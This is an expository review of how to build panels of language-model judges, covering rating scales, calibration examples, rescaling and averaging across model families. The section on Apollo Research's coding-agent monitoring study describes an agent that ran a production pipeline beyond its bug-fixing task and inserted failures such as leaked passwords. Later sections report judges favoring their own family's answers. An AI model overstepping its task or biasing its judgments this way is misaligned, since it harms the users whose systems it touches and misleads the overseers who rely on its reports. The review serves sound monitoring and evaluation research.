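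The −3 to 3 scale probably did worse for toxicity because zero looks like the natural score for a harmless sentence, which should get a −3. Converted to the 1–7 range, that zero becomes a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". For sentiment, zero does mean neutral, and the scale did about as well as 1 to 7. Detailed prompts that defined each number reduced the problem. Like toxicity, interestingness and abstraction run from a little to a lot, so a scale centered on zero would probably be a bad choice for them too.

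The two finer scales had the lowest errors, partly because the human averages contain fractions. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 will miss an average of 3.5 by at least half a point, while one step on the 0–100 scale is worth only 0.06 points after conversion. Not every model benefited. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

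*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the human average and the model average, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Like Krippendorff's alpha, this measure falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

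However, Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A rater who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. Their experiment varied the range of the numbers, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's also varied the number of steps. Another difference is that Li and colleagues' students scored everything again on each scale, so a change of scale could affect people as well as models. The dip at 0 to 10 may well come from the students, since they agreed with one another slightly less on that scale than on the other two, while the models agreed slightly more.

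The advantage of the 0–5 scale over the 0–100 scale is also small, and which scale does best depends on the task. The 0–100 scale was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and the 0–10 scale was best for rating chatbot answers, though each result rests on only 25 items. The task mattered much more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for chatbot answers.

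Researchers also can't safely convert scores from one scale to another. Li and colleagues checked whether each model gave the same items equivalent scores on all three scales. The average intraclass correlation across scales was 0.96 for questions about moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers.

### Bunched scores and ties

A long scale helps little if a judge uses only a small part of it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested 12 judges on 5,000 pairs of responses. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair, and the judges scored every response separately. Preferred responses often got more than 8 out of 10, but two of the larger judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

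When scores bunch together, some of them tie. The paper reports how often a judge scored the preferred response higher than the other and how often the judge scored it at least as high. The difference between these two rates is the share of ties. The table gives the figures for two of the judges.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
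| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many ties for both judges but helped only Llama. Llama's ties fell by about 15 percentage points, of which 11 became correct rankings and 4 became wrong ones. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, split almost evenly between correct and wrong rankings, which is about what random guessing would produce. A drop in ties therefore doesn't prove that a judge can tell items apart.

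One remedy is to use the probabilities behind a score instead of the score itself. The researcher multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

weighted score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5).

A finding with a 30% probability of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5 gets a weighted score of 3.8. Another with 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 gets 4.2. The most likely score is 4 for both, so a judge that reports only whole numbers would usually score them the same. Weighted scores also don't vary between runs, because they involve no random sampling.

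Across ten benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 80% of pairs correctly with weighted scores, up from 76% with ordinary scores out of 10 and ties broken at random. Qwen3 14B fell from 74% to 64%, so the method depends on how informative a model's probabilities are. It also requires access to those probabilities, and it helps less when a model reasons before scoring, because the model then tends to assign nearly all the probability to one number.

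### How to phrase the request

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different scores. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 short prompts that asked for a rating of a journal article's quality from its title and abstract. The scale came from Britain's national research assessment and runs from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading). Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 2,780 articles ten times with each prompt, which took more than 1.6 million queries. The goal was to match the scores that one researcher had given all the articles himself.

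Gemma gave most articles the same score. In one typical run, 2,643 of the 2,780 articles got 3*, and no query ever returned a 1*. Averaging repeated scores recovers some of the lost information. If a model gives one article 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 and another 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the most common score is 3 for both, but the averages of 3.2 and 2.6 rank the first article higher. For this reason, the study judged prompts by the Spearman correlation between the scores they produced and the researcher's scores.

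Among prompts that meant the same thing, the correlation ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Telling Gemma to judge "based on the title and abstract" made a larger difference. Requests with that phrase had correlations of about 0.2, while a similar request without it averaged 0.35.

Mixing equivalent wordings worked better than repeating one. For the request that simply listed the four scores, ten queries with the same wording gave an average correlation of 0.348, and the best single wording reached 0.357. Ten queries spread over the different wordings reached 0.373. The gain is small, but in 11 of 15 sets of prompts the mixture beat the best wording in the set, which a researcher without human scores could not identify.

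Allowing fractions made Gemma's scores slightly more accurate too, but less consistent, which is the opposite of what arbitrary criteria do. When the prompt allowed "a value between" the four scores, the average correlation was 0.377, and Gemma used at least 14 different scores in a run instead of two or three. An article had a 29% chance of getting a different score on the next run, compared with 3% for the whole-number version.

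The best prompts for Gemma were close to the worst for a small ChatGPT model. Across the 58 prompts, the two models' results had a correlation of −0.68, and ChatGPT did worse with fractions. Using one prompt for every model in a panel may therefore improve some models' results and worsen others'.

Averaging over all 58 prompts did better than the best single prompt for each of the other five models. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, single prompts ranged from 0.027 to 0.403, and the average over all of them reached 0.446. But these models answered each prompt only once, so the average used 58 queries and each single prompt used one. Some of the improvement must come from the extra queries rather than the varied wording. Gemma's smaller gains are a fairer measure of the effect of wording because they compare ten queries with ten.

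Rewording a rubric can also change which models are strict. Sunkavalli had 11 models grade essays with a rubric and a paraphrase of it, and ranked the models from most lenient to most strict each time. He compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric but 0.56 for the English one. A researcher who corrects for a model's leniency under one wording can't assume the correction still works under another.

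### Why averaging keeps a rubric's faults

The score that one rater gives to one item can be written as a sum:

score = target + rubric fault + rater's own error + noise.

Averaging can partly cancel the last two terms because they differ between raters, but it doesn't reduce the rubric fault, which is the same in every rater's score.

Suppose a researcher thinks response length is a shallow property that deserves a 2 for abstraction, but the rubric asks how much text a rater would need to examine, which leads to a 4. Three raters follow the rubric with individual errors of −1, 0 and +1, so they give 3, 4 and 5. Averaging cancels their individual errors but leaves the score at 4, two points too high. Raters with no individual errors would all give that same wrong score. Using thirty raters or asking each one ten times wouldn't reduce the rubric's error, and neither would mixing several wordings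 of the rubric unless some of them dropped the faulty question.

The same thing happened when real models rated toxicity from −3 to 3. Designs that used this scale over-rated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The average size of their bias, ignoring its direction, was also 0.31, so almost no under-rating offset the over-rating. Since the bias of an average is the average of the biases, averaging the scores of all ten models would leave the 0.31-point bias in place. With a scale of 0 to 1, the typical bias of a single model was 0.10.

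## What calibration examples do

Calibration examples are scored items in the prompt, meant to show models what the scores mean. If a rubric only defines a 3 as "moderately interesting", one model may give a 3 to anything that isn't dull, while another may give it only to findings that most researchers would stop to read.

A scored example in the prompt changes the probabilities that a model assigns to each score. If a lenient model would give most formatting differences a 3, showing it one with a score of 1 makes low scores more likely for similar items. Likewise, an example of a safety problem with a score of 5 makes higher scores more likely from a strict model that would otherwise give serious safety problems a 3. Because every model in the panel reads the same examples, their standards should move closer together. Kempf and colleagues relied on this when they told their raters to match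 the strictness of examples at 1, 3 and 5.

A model that scores everything too high by the same amount doesn't change the panel's ranking, so its leniency doesn't matter when a researcher only needs the ranking. The models need a shared standard when the researcher reports the average itself, for instance to say that most findings were dull, or replaces one model and compares the new scores with the old ones.

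### Scale, meaning and pull

Calibration examples can affect scores in three ways, each of which can make raters agree more. They can align the scale by showing how much of the property an item needs to score a 3. They can clarify what the property means by showing which features of an item count. They can also pull scores toward the numbers in the prompt, regardless of the item being rated.

The table shows each effect separately for a rater that starts out scoring a point too high on average and also ranks finding A too high. The numbers are made up.

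| Finding | Target | No examples | Scale aligned | Meaning learned | Pulled toward a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

Aligning the scale removes the extra point but leaves A above B. Learning the meaning puts the findings in the right order but leaves each of them a point too high. The pull toward 3 lowers the rater's mean absolute error even though it makes the rater worse at telling findings apart, since three of the four now get the same score. Two raters with the same pull will also agree more closely. Lower error or higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that a model learned anything from the examples.

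### One scored example

Lail and Markham (2026) measured the effect of giving a judge a single scored example in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers factual accuracy, relevance, maths, instruction-following and safety. Each prompt has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and was counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than all three others.

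In the calibration test, the judge also saw a response to a different prompt, along with a score out of 10 that GPT-5.4 had given it in a single earlier call. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct response, with one call per response and with the average of eight calls.

| Example in the prompt | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Correct response, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
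| Incorrect response, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, an example added between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points, a small gain given that the 95% confidence interval around the 71.7% extends 2.1 points either way. An example from another category helped as much as a correct response from the same category. A scored maths answer contains little information about when to refuse a harmful request, so Lail and Markham think the examples made the judge use the scale more consistently rather than giving it information about the category. Incorrect responses made slightly better examples than correct ones, possibly because it is easier to tell a response from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one.

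The gain from a calibration example disappeared with eight calls. Lail and Markham argue that averaging had already removed most of the noise that an example would have reduced. A one-sentence definition of what the judge should look for in each category, such as valid reasoning steps in maths, still added 2.1 points with eight calls. Adding an example to that definition then lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6%, and from 81.5% to 79.2% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The first drop is well within the margin of error.

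This experiment provides little evidence about whether examples make different models' scores agree more closely. The same judge scored all four responses to a prompt, and a judge that scores everything two points too high usually still picks the same winner. Examples could therefore have aligned GPT-5.4's scale perfectly with another model's without raising its accuracy. A panel would also need example scores from a different source. If GPT-5.4 scored the example and the researcher showed it to every model in the panel, the other models could adopt GPT-5.4's leniency.

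### Examples and instructions together

Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose ten models rated sentences for toxicity and sentiment, also varied how detailed the prompt was. The shortest prompt stated only the task and the scale. The medium prompt added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest defined every score, set out principles and a step-by-step procedure, and gave more examples. Bias and error in the table mean the same as in their comparison of scales.

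| Prompt | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Long | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

A more detailed prompt helped with toxicity but made almost no difference to sentiment, probably because people, and perhaps models, already share a standard for sentiment. Human raters agreed more on sentiment (alpha of 0.86) than on toxicity (0.68). Interestingness is probably closer to toxicity in this respect, so a detailed prompt may help more with it than with sentiment.

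Much of the reduction in toxicity bias came from fixing the confusing −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the bias was 0.14 with the short prompt, 0.10 with the medium one and 0.11 with the long one. The instructions also changed at the same time as the examples, so their effects can't be separated. The large drop in error between the medium and long prompts could be due entirely to the definitions. A cleaner experiment would add examples to a prompt and change nothing else.

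In a separate task, the same ten models marked answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. A more detailed prompt barely changed their accuracy but made them stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their mistakes with the short prompt but only 52% with the long one, and nine of the ten models moved in this direction. So a prompt can change a model's standard without making it better at telling good items from bad ones. A shift in the same direction also doesn't necessarily bring the models' standards closer together, since a lenient model and a strict one can both become stricter and stay just as far apart.

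### Examples that people have scored

A better test of whether examples teach a property is to give the model human-rated examples and check whether it then ranks new items more as people do. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People and models rated 405 answers from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Three models then rated them again with up to three human-rated examples in the prompt for each language and criterion. The table shows each model's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

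| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters) | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Aya Expanse (32 billion) | 0.011 | 0.019 |

Examples improved all three models. With them, Sarvam-M's ratings had a correlation of 0.184 with people's ratings, higher than the much newer GPT-5.5 reached without them (0.123). But a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings. The human ratings may partly explain the low figure. They were pooled from 15 people, and the released data don't show who rated what, so nobody can work out how well the raters agreed or how high a model could have scored.

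The examples had a much larger effect on how the models used the scale, leading them to give more high and low scores. With examples, the average standard deviation of the models' scores rose from about a third of that of the human ratings to nearly two thirds. Mukherjee and colleagues also broke down the change in each model's scores and found that only about 1% of it was new movement toward people's ratings, so the examples did little to improve which answers got high or low scores. Most of the rest was unrelated to those ratings or exaggerated differences already present in the model's scores.

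Combining examples with extra training didn't improve the best result. A version of Sarvam-M trained on people's preferences and shown three examples again reached 0.184. It did improve on all four criteria, whereas examples alone left completeness unchanged. Nobody tried this combination on the other two models.

How much examples help also depends on the model. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four small models check chatbot responses against yes-or-no questions about European and French rules, such as whether a response states its limits. Five examples per criterion raised agreement with the answer key by 11.8 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B. Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B lost 0.2 points overall, gaining 43.7 on questions about malicious instructions but losing 30 on questions about human oversight.

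The test used only 44 cases, and Dussert estimates that the margin of error for a single criterion could be up to 30 points either way, so those swings may be partly chance. Small models also tended to rate responses as compliant even when they weren't. Some of the gains may therefore have come from the examples making the models less likely to approve responses, rather than better at understanding the rules.

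### Rescaling the scores afterwards

Rescaling is the main alternative for aligning raters. The researcher leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the scores afterwards so that they match a set of human scores. A common version matches the average and the spread:

new score = human average + (old score − rater's average) × (human spread ÷ rater's spread).

Spread here is the standard deviation. The researcher calculates both averages and both spreads from items that people and the rater have all scored. Suppose a rater averages 4 with a spread of 0.5, while people average 3 with a spread of 1. The rater's 4 becomes a 3, and its 4.5 becomes 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

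Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested how many human-scored items calibration takes. They used recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated in surveys how well the conversations went. Several models scored the same conversations, and the researchers measured the distance between the distributions of each model's scores and the human scores. Without rescaling, the distance averaged 0.70. Rescaling with 8 randomly chosen conversations lowered it to 0.64, with 32 to 0.51, and with 128 to 0.45. Choosing the conversations by computer search made small sets almost as good as large ones, and the researchers recommend a fixed set of 32.

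Fitting a line by least squares, the usual way to predict one set of numbers from another, made the distance slightly worse when the researchers used random sets. This is probably because least squares compresses the scores when a rater correlates weakly with people. The spread of the rescaled scores equals the human spread multiplied by the correlation. No model's correlation with the human scores was above 0.32, so the rescaled scores would have less than a third of the human spread.

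Rescaling also worked on material it had not been fitted to. Züfle and colleagues fitted it to the strangers' conversations, then applied it to 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight. The average distance between the models' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Although the models now shared a scale, they were still poor judges of which of two calls had handled the task better. People agreed with the other raters' verdict 84% of the time, while no model beat the 65% achieved by always choosing the shorter call.

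This is unavoidable, because this kind of rescaling never changes the order in which a rater ranks items or separates two items with the same score. But it can change a panel's ranking, because a model that uses the whole scale has more influence on an average than one that gives nearly everything a 3. Rescaling evens out their influence, which helps if the two models are about equally accurate and hurts if the one with the wider spread of scores was more accurate.

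Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether rescaling could replace calibration examples. They took trained versions of Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, fitted a separate rescaling for each criterion, and measured how well the scores correlated with people's scores over all four criteria at once.

| Human-scored items used | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
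| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Rescaling can change the correlation here because it adjusts each criterion separately, so a bad fit shifts one criterion's scores relative to the others. With only a few items, the fitted line may even slope the wrong way. Rescaling with 80 items or fewer made results worse, and even with 160 items, neither model reached the 0.184 that Sarvam-M achieved with examples. Those examples required at most 36 human ratings, three for each of four criteria in three languages.

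The examples must therefore have changed how the model rated individual answers, if only a little, in a way that stretching and shifting the scores could not. For a researcher who just wants different models to use the same scale, about 32 human-scored items and the simple formula may be enough. Neither method made the models' rankings closely match people's.

### Whose taste the examples carry

A researcher who has no human scores must choose the examples and decide what score each should get. None of these studies tests how those choices affect a panel, so the argument here is based on reasoning rather than a finding.

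Suppose a group of practitioners would give an average score of 3 to the finding that a new chatbot uses more tables, because tables sometimes break their software. Without examples, the three raters in a panel give it a 2, a 3 and a 4, which average to the practitioners' 3. The researcher, who thinks formatting is dull, then adds a formatting difference as the example of a 1. All three raters now give the finding a 2, so they agree perfectly but their average is a point too low.

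The new error is harder to notice than the old disagreement. A reader who sees scores of 2, 3 and 4 can tell that the rating is uncertain, but three identical scores look reliable. Adding more models wouldn't help, because they would all get the same example.

Examples can also teach a model preferences that the researcher doesn't have. If the example of a 5 describes a safety problem, is twice as long as the others and names a specific trigger, it doesn't show which of these features led to the score. The model might start to give longer items higher scores.

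The researcher's taste may be exactly what the scores are supposed to measure. A safety team sorting findings for its own use can reasonably show the panel of models examples of what the team cares about. The scores are misleading, though, if someone presents them as the value of a finding to practitioners in general, which is how the rubric of Kempf and colleagues defines interestingness.

A few examples may also have too little influence to convey a researcher's taste. In Lail and Markham's study, an example from an unrelated category worked about as well as a relevant one, and in the health study, human-rated examples barely changed the models' rankings. But examples with so little influence probably can't teach the models what the property means either. Anyone who relies on examples to explain interestingness risks conveying one person's view of it.

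The risk is probably smaller for abstraction, because a reader can check whether an example concerns a single word or the strategy of a whole response, and can object if its score doesn't fit the rubric. Readers can't check an example of a "very interesting" finding in a similar way.

Taking examples from human ratings reduces the problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used sentences that their human raters agreed on and whose average score was close to a score the prompt needed to illustrate. The health study used a fixed rule to choose among the human-rated answers, starting with the shortest and rotating through the possible scores. Both methods replace one person's taste with a group's, although someone still has to choose the group. Requiring agreement also leaves out the contested items, on which raters most need guidance. If people disagree about most moderately interesting findings, there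 may be no agreed example of a 3 to put in the prompt.

A researcher could measure the effect directly by asking two colleagues with different interests to each choose a set of examples, then having the same panel score the same findings with each set. If the two rankings differ more than rankings from repeated runs with one set, the colleagues' tastes are influencing the results through the examples. The models might still agree closely with one another under each set, but that agreement wouldn't show which ranking to trust.

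## Why averaging across model families reduces error

Even with a clear rubric and well-chosen examples, each model in a panel makes some mistakes of its own. Averaging helps because some of these mistakes cancel out, but how much it helps depends on what kind of mistakes they are. A model's score for an item has five parts:

score = target + shared error + leniency + item-specific bias + noise.

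Shared error affects all the models and includes any fault in the rubric. Of the other three errors, only noise changes when the same model scores the item again.

Suppose a finding deserves a 2 and a model gives it a 4. Half a point of the error might come from a vague line in the rubric that misleads every model, half a point from the model's tendency to score all findings too high, half a point from its tendency to overrate findings about computer code, and half a point from chance.

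### Several models or several calls

Variance measures how much errors differ from item to item. It is the average squared distance from the mean error, so its square root gives a typical distance in points. Leniency doesn't affect variance, because it is the same for every item.

Suppose k models each score an item once, and their item-specific biases are independent and have the same variance. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of k biases has k times the variance of one. Dividing that sum by k to get an average divides its variance by k², which leaves 1/k of the variance of a single bias. Noise shrinks in the same way. The shared error is identical in all k scores, so the average contains all of it:

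error variance with k models = Var(shared) + [Var(item-specific) + Var(noise)] / k.

If the researcher instead calls one model m times, the item-specific bias comes back in every call and only the noise shrinks:

error variance with m calls to one model = Var(shared) + Var(item-specific) + Var(noise) / m.

The table works this out for made-up variances of 0.20 for shared error, 0.30 for item-specific bias and 0.10 for noise.

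| Scores averaged | All from one model | Each from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, averaging two different models gives less error than averaging any number of calls to one model. The typical error is 0.77 points for a single call, 0.73 for three calls to one model, and 0.58 for three models. Using three models gives two thirds of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited number could. The squared error can't fall below 0.20 with any number of models, because that much comes from an error they all share.

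A researcher can also combine the two methods, but calling three models three times each gives a variance of 0.31, barely better than the 0.33 from calling each once. Using the same nine calls on nine different models would give 0.24. Resampling works about as well as adding models only when the models have a lot of noise and little item-specific bias.

The formula for k models assumes that they are all equally accurate, which real models aren't. Suppose a good model's own errors (its item-specific bias and noise together) have a variance of 0.40, and a weaker model's have a variance of w. When the two models' scores are averaged, the variance from these errors is (0.40 + w)/4, which is below 0.40 as long as w is below 1.20. The shared error stays the same. So adding a weaker model can improve on the good model alone even if the weaker model's own errors have almost three times the variance,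 but beyond three times it makes the result worse.

The other assumption is that the models' own errors are independent, which is why we use several model families. Models from one developer often have similar training, so they may overrate the same items. If two models had exactly the same item-specific biases, adding the second would be no better than calling the first one again.

### Leniency and rankings

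When the same panel scores every item, leniency shifts all the averages by the same amount. Suppose one model scores every item a point too high, another half a point too high, and the last half a point too low. Every average is then a third of a point too high, which changes neither the ranking nor the gaps between items. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute scores are hard to interpret but consider the relative rankings informative.

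This only works if every model scores every item, but a call may fail, or a model may return output that the software can't read as a score. The next table shows what can happen when a strict model's score is missing.

| Finding | Strict model | Middle model | Lenient model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B, with a score missing | – | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |

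Finding A ranks higher when the scores are complete. If the strict model's score for B is missing, B overtakes A even though its other two scores are unchanged. Repeating the failed call avoids the problem. The example scores that Kempf and colleagues published show no sign of incomplete panels, since none ends in .5, as an average of two scores can.

### Sixteen models on coding sessions

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) provides the most direct test of averaging against resampling. A model inserted a failure, such as a leaked password or an unauthorized deletion, into each of a set of records of real sessions in which agents wrote software. Sixteen models then scored the severity of the failures in 2,904 sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. For each session, several other model calls, with access to details of the inserted failure, produced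 a reference score through rounds of scoring, review and correction.

Averaging scores from different models worked better than averaging repeated scores from one model, most clearly on mean absolute error. The largest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained little from repeated calls because their scores hardly changed between calls. Smaller models gained more, but a second call still nearly always helped more when it went to a different model.

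The formulas predict this when models have little noise and a lot of item-specific bias. Differences in leniency probably explain why the advantage was clearest on mean absolute error. Averaging a strict model with a lenient one brings scores closer to the reference, which lowers that error but does not improve the Spearman correlation.

Two of the sessions show when averaging works. In one, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a file, correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

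| Session | Reference | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized production run | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Public token in a file | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.67 |

For the token, two models scored too high and one too low, so their errors partly cancel. The models miss the reference by 2.33 points on average, but their average score misses it by only 1.67. For the production run, all three scored too low, so no errors cancel and the average score is off by 2 points, the same as the models' average error. Averaging still protects against choosing the wrong model, since GPT-5.5 was the closest on the production run but by far the furthest off on the token.

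Apollo Research also measured how strongly residuals, the gaps between a model's scores and the reference scores, correlated between models. Correlations reached 0.78 among the Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern, so models from the same developer don't always make similar errors.

Averaging the scores of two equally accurate models whose residuals have correlation r leaves (1 + r)/2 of the error variance. A correlation of 0.78 leaves 89%, so adding a second, very similar Claude model removes only about a tenth. In the made-up example, the correlation between two models is 0.33 (0.20 out of 0.60), so averaging leaves 67%.

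The best groups of two or three models all mixed families. Opus 4.8 alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest mean absolute error of any trio, at 0.82 points, compared with roughly 0.88 for Opus 4.8 alone.

These gains are small. In the made-up example, going from one model to three reduced the typical error by a quarter, while here the reduction is about 7%. It is smaller partly because the comparison is with one of the best single models rather than an average one, and partly because the models shared some of their errors, as they did on the production run.

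The trio with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.89 per session, about twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone. But Apollo Research found that the average of two cheap models often beat a single call to an expensive one. It recommends Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.044 per session, for researchers on a small budget, although it lists Nano among the models that are rarely useful on their own. Nano tends to infer worst-case harm from routine actions, so its mistakes may differ enough from those of Gemini 3 Flash to be useful.

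The main weakness of the study is that models also produced the reference scores. The researchers refined that process until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed, but it could still be biased. In particular, a reference that several models produced together may resemble a panel's average more than any one model's score, which would exaggerate the benefit of averaging.

Apollo Research also picked the best groups and measured their performance on the same sessions. Sixteen models can form 560 different trios, and the top scorer will usually have benefited from some luck, so Apollo Research describes the best groups' results as an upper bound. Its broader finding that different models beat repeated calls to the same model doesn't depend on selecting the best group.

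### How much leniency cancels

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much averaging reduces leniency, using people's ratings as the reference. They combined their sentiment and toxicity judges into groups of three and calculated how far each group over- or under-rated the sentences on average. The table shows how much smaller this bias was for groups than for single judges.

| Judges in the group | Sentiment | Toxicity |
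|---|---|---|
| Different models, with prompts and scales free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Different models, same prompt and scale | 27.9% | 18.6% |

If the leniencies of three models were independent and centered on zero, averaging would reduce their typical size by 42%, because 1/√3 is about 0.58. The reductions in the table are all smaller, which suggests that the models shared some leniency.

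The confusing scale from −3 to 3 probably explains why different models with the same prompt and scale did so much worse on toxicity. If three judges all use that scale, they share its fault, but a group with varied scales usually includes judges that don't use it. Varying only the scale, with a single model and prompt, reduced toxicity bias by 25.2%. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the reduction was only 4.6%.

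A single judge's average bias was only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale, so even the best reductions amount to about 0.03 and 0.06 points. Adding a second judge helped most, and adding judges beyond the third helped little.

For groups of models, Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured only this overall bias, not the error on individual sentences. Their result therefore supports using several models when the level of the scores matters. It isn't direct evidence that a panel ranks items better, because a panel's leniency doesn't affect its ranking.

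### Do models favor their own family?

A model may also give higher scores to text that it or a related model wrote. This bias is item-specific, but it goes in the same direction for every item from one source, so scoring more items doesn't remove it.

Averaging across model families dilutes a rater's favoritism toward its own family's writing. If one of three raters adds 0.6 points to everything its own family wrote, the panel's average for those items rises by only 0.2. If all three raters have the same bias and each of their families wrote some of the items, every family gets the same 0.2 points and the comparison between them is fair. A fourth family with no rater on the panel would be at a disadvantage.

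Verga and colleagues found signs of both the problem and the dilution. They compared each judge's accuracy scores for several models with those from human annotators. On one set of questions, the judge that overstated a model's accuracy the most was the model itself. The gaps between judge and human scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

It is hard to measure favoritism because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by having different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers calculated

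self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For answers from a judge's whole model family, including the judge's own answers, the difference was 1.27 places. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced self-preference by 0.09 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

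The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, but those scores are misleading because they partly reflect how lenient each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so it must have marked the other answers down by even more.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to measure how much models favor other models in their family. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers, but no model judged its own answers. The table shows how often two of the families won, with ties counted as half a win.

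| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

With answer quality held equal, Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families by the same amount. A simpler measure, which compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across all four families, the corrected differences ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. These may understate the favoritism, because judges often picked a different winner when the answers switched order, and those cases counted as ties.

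Judges may prefer answers from their own family because those answers are more familiar. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in their own family's answers as in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical link between family and preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to a related judge.

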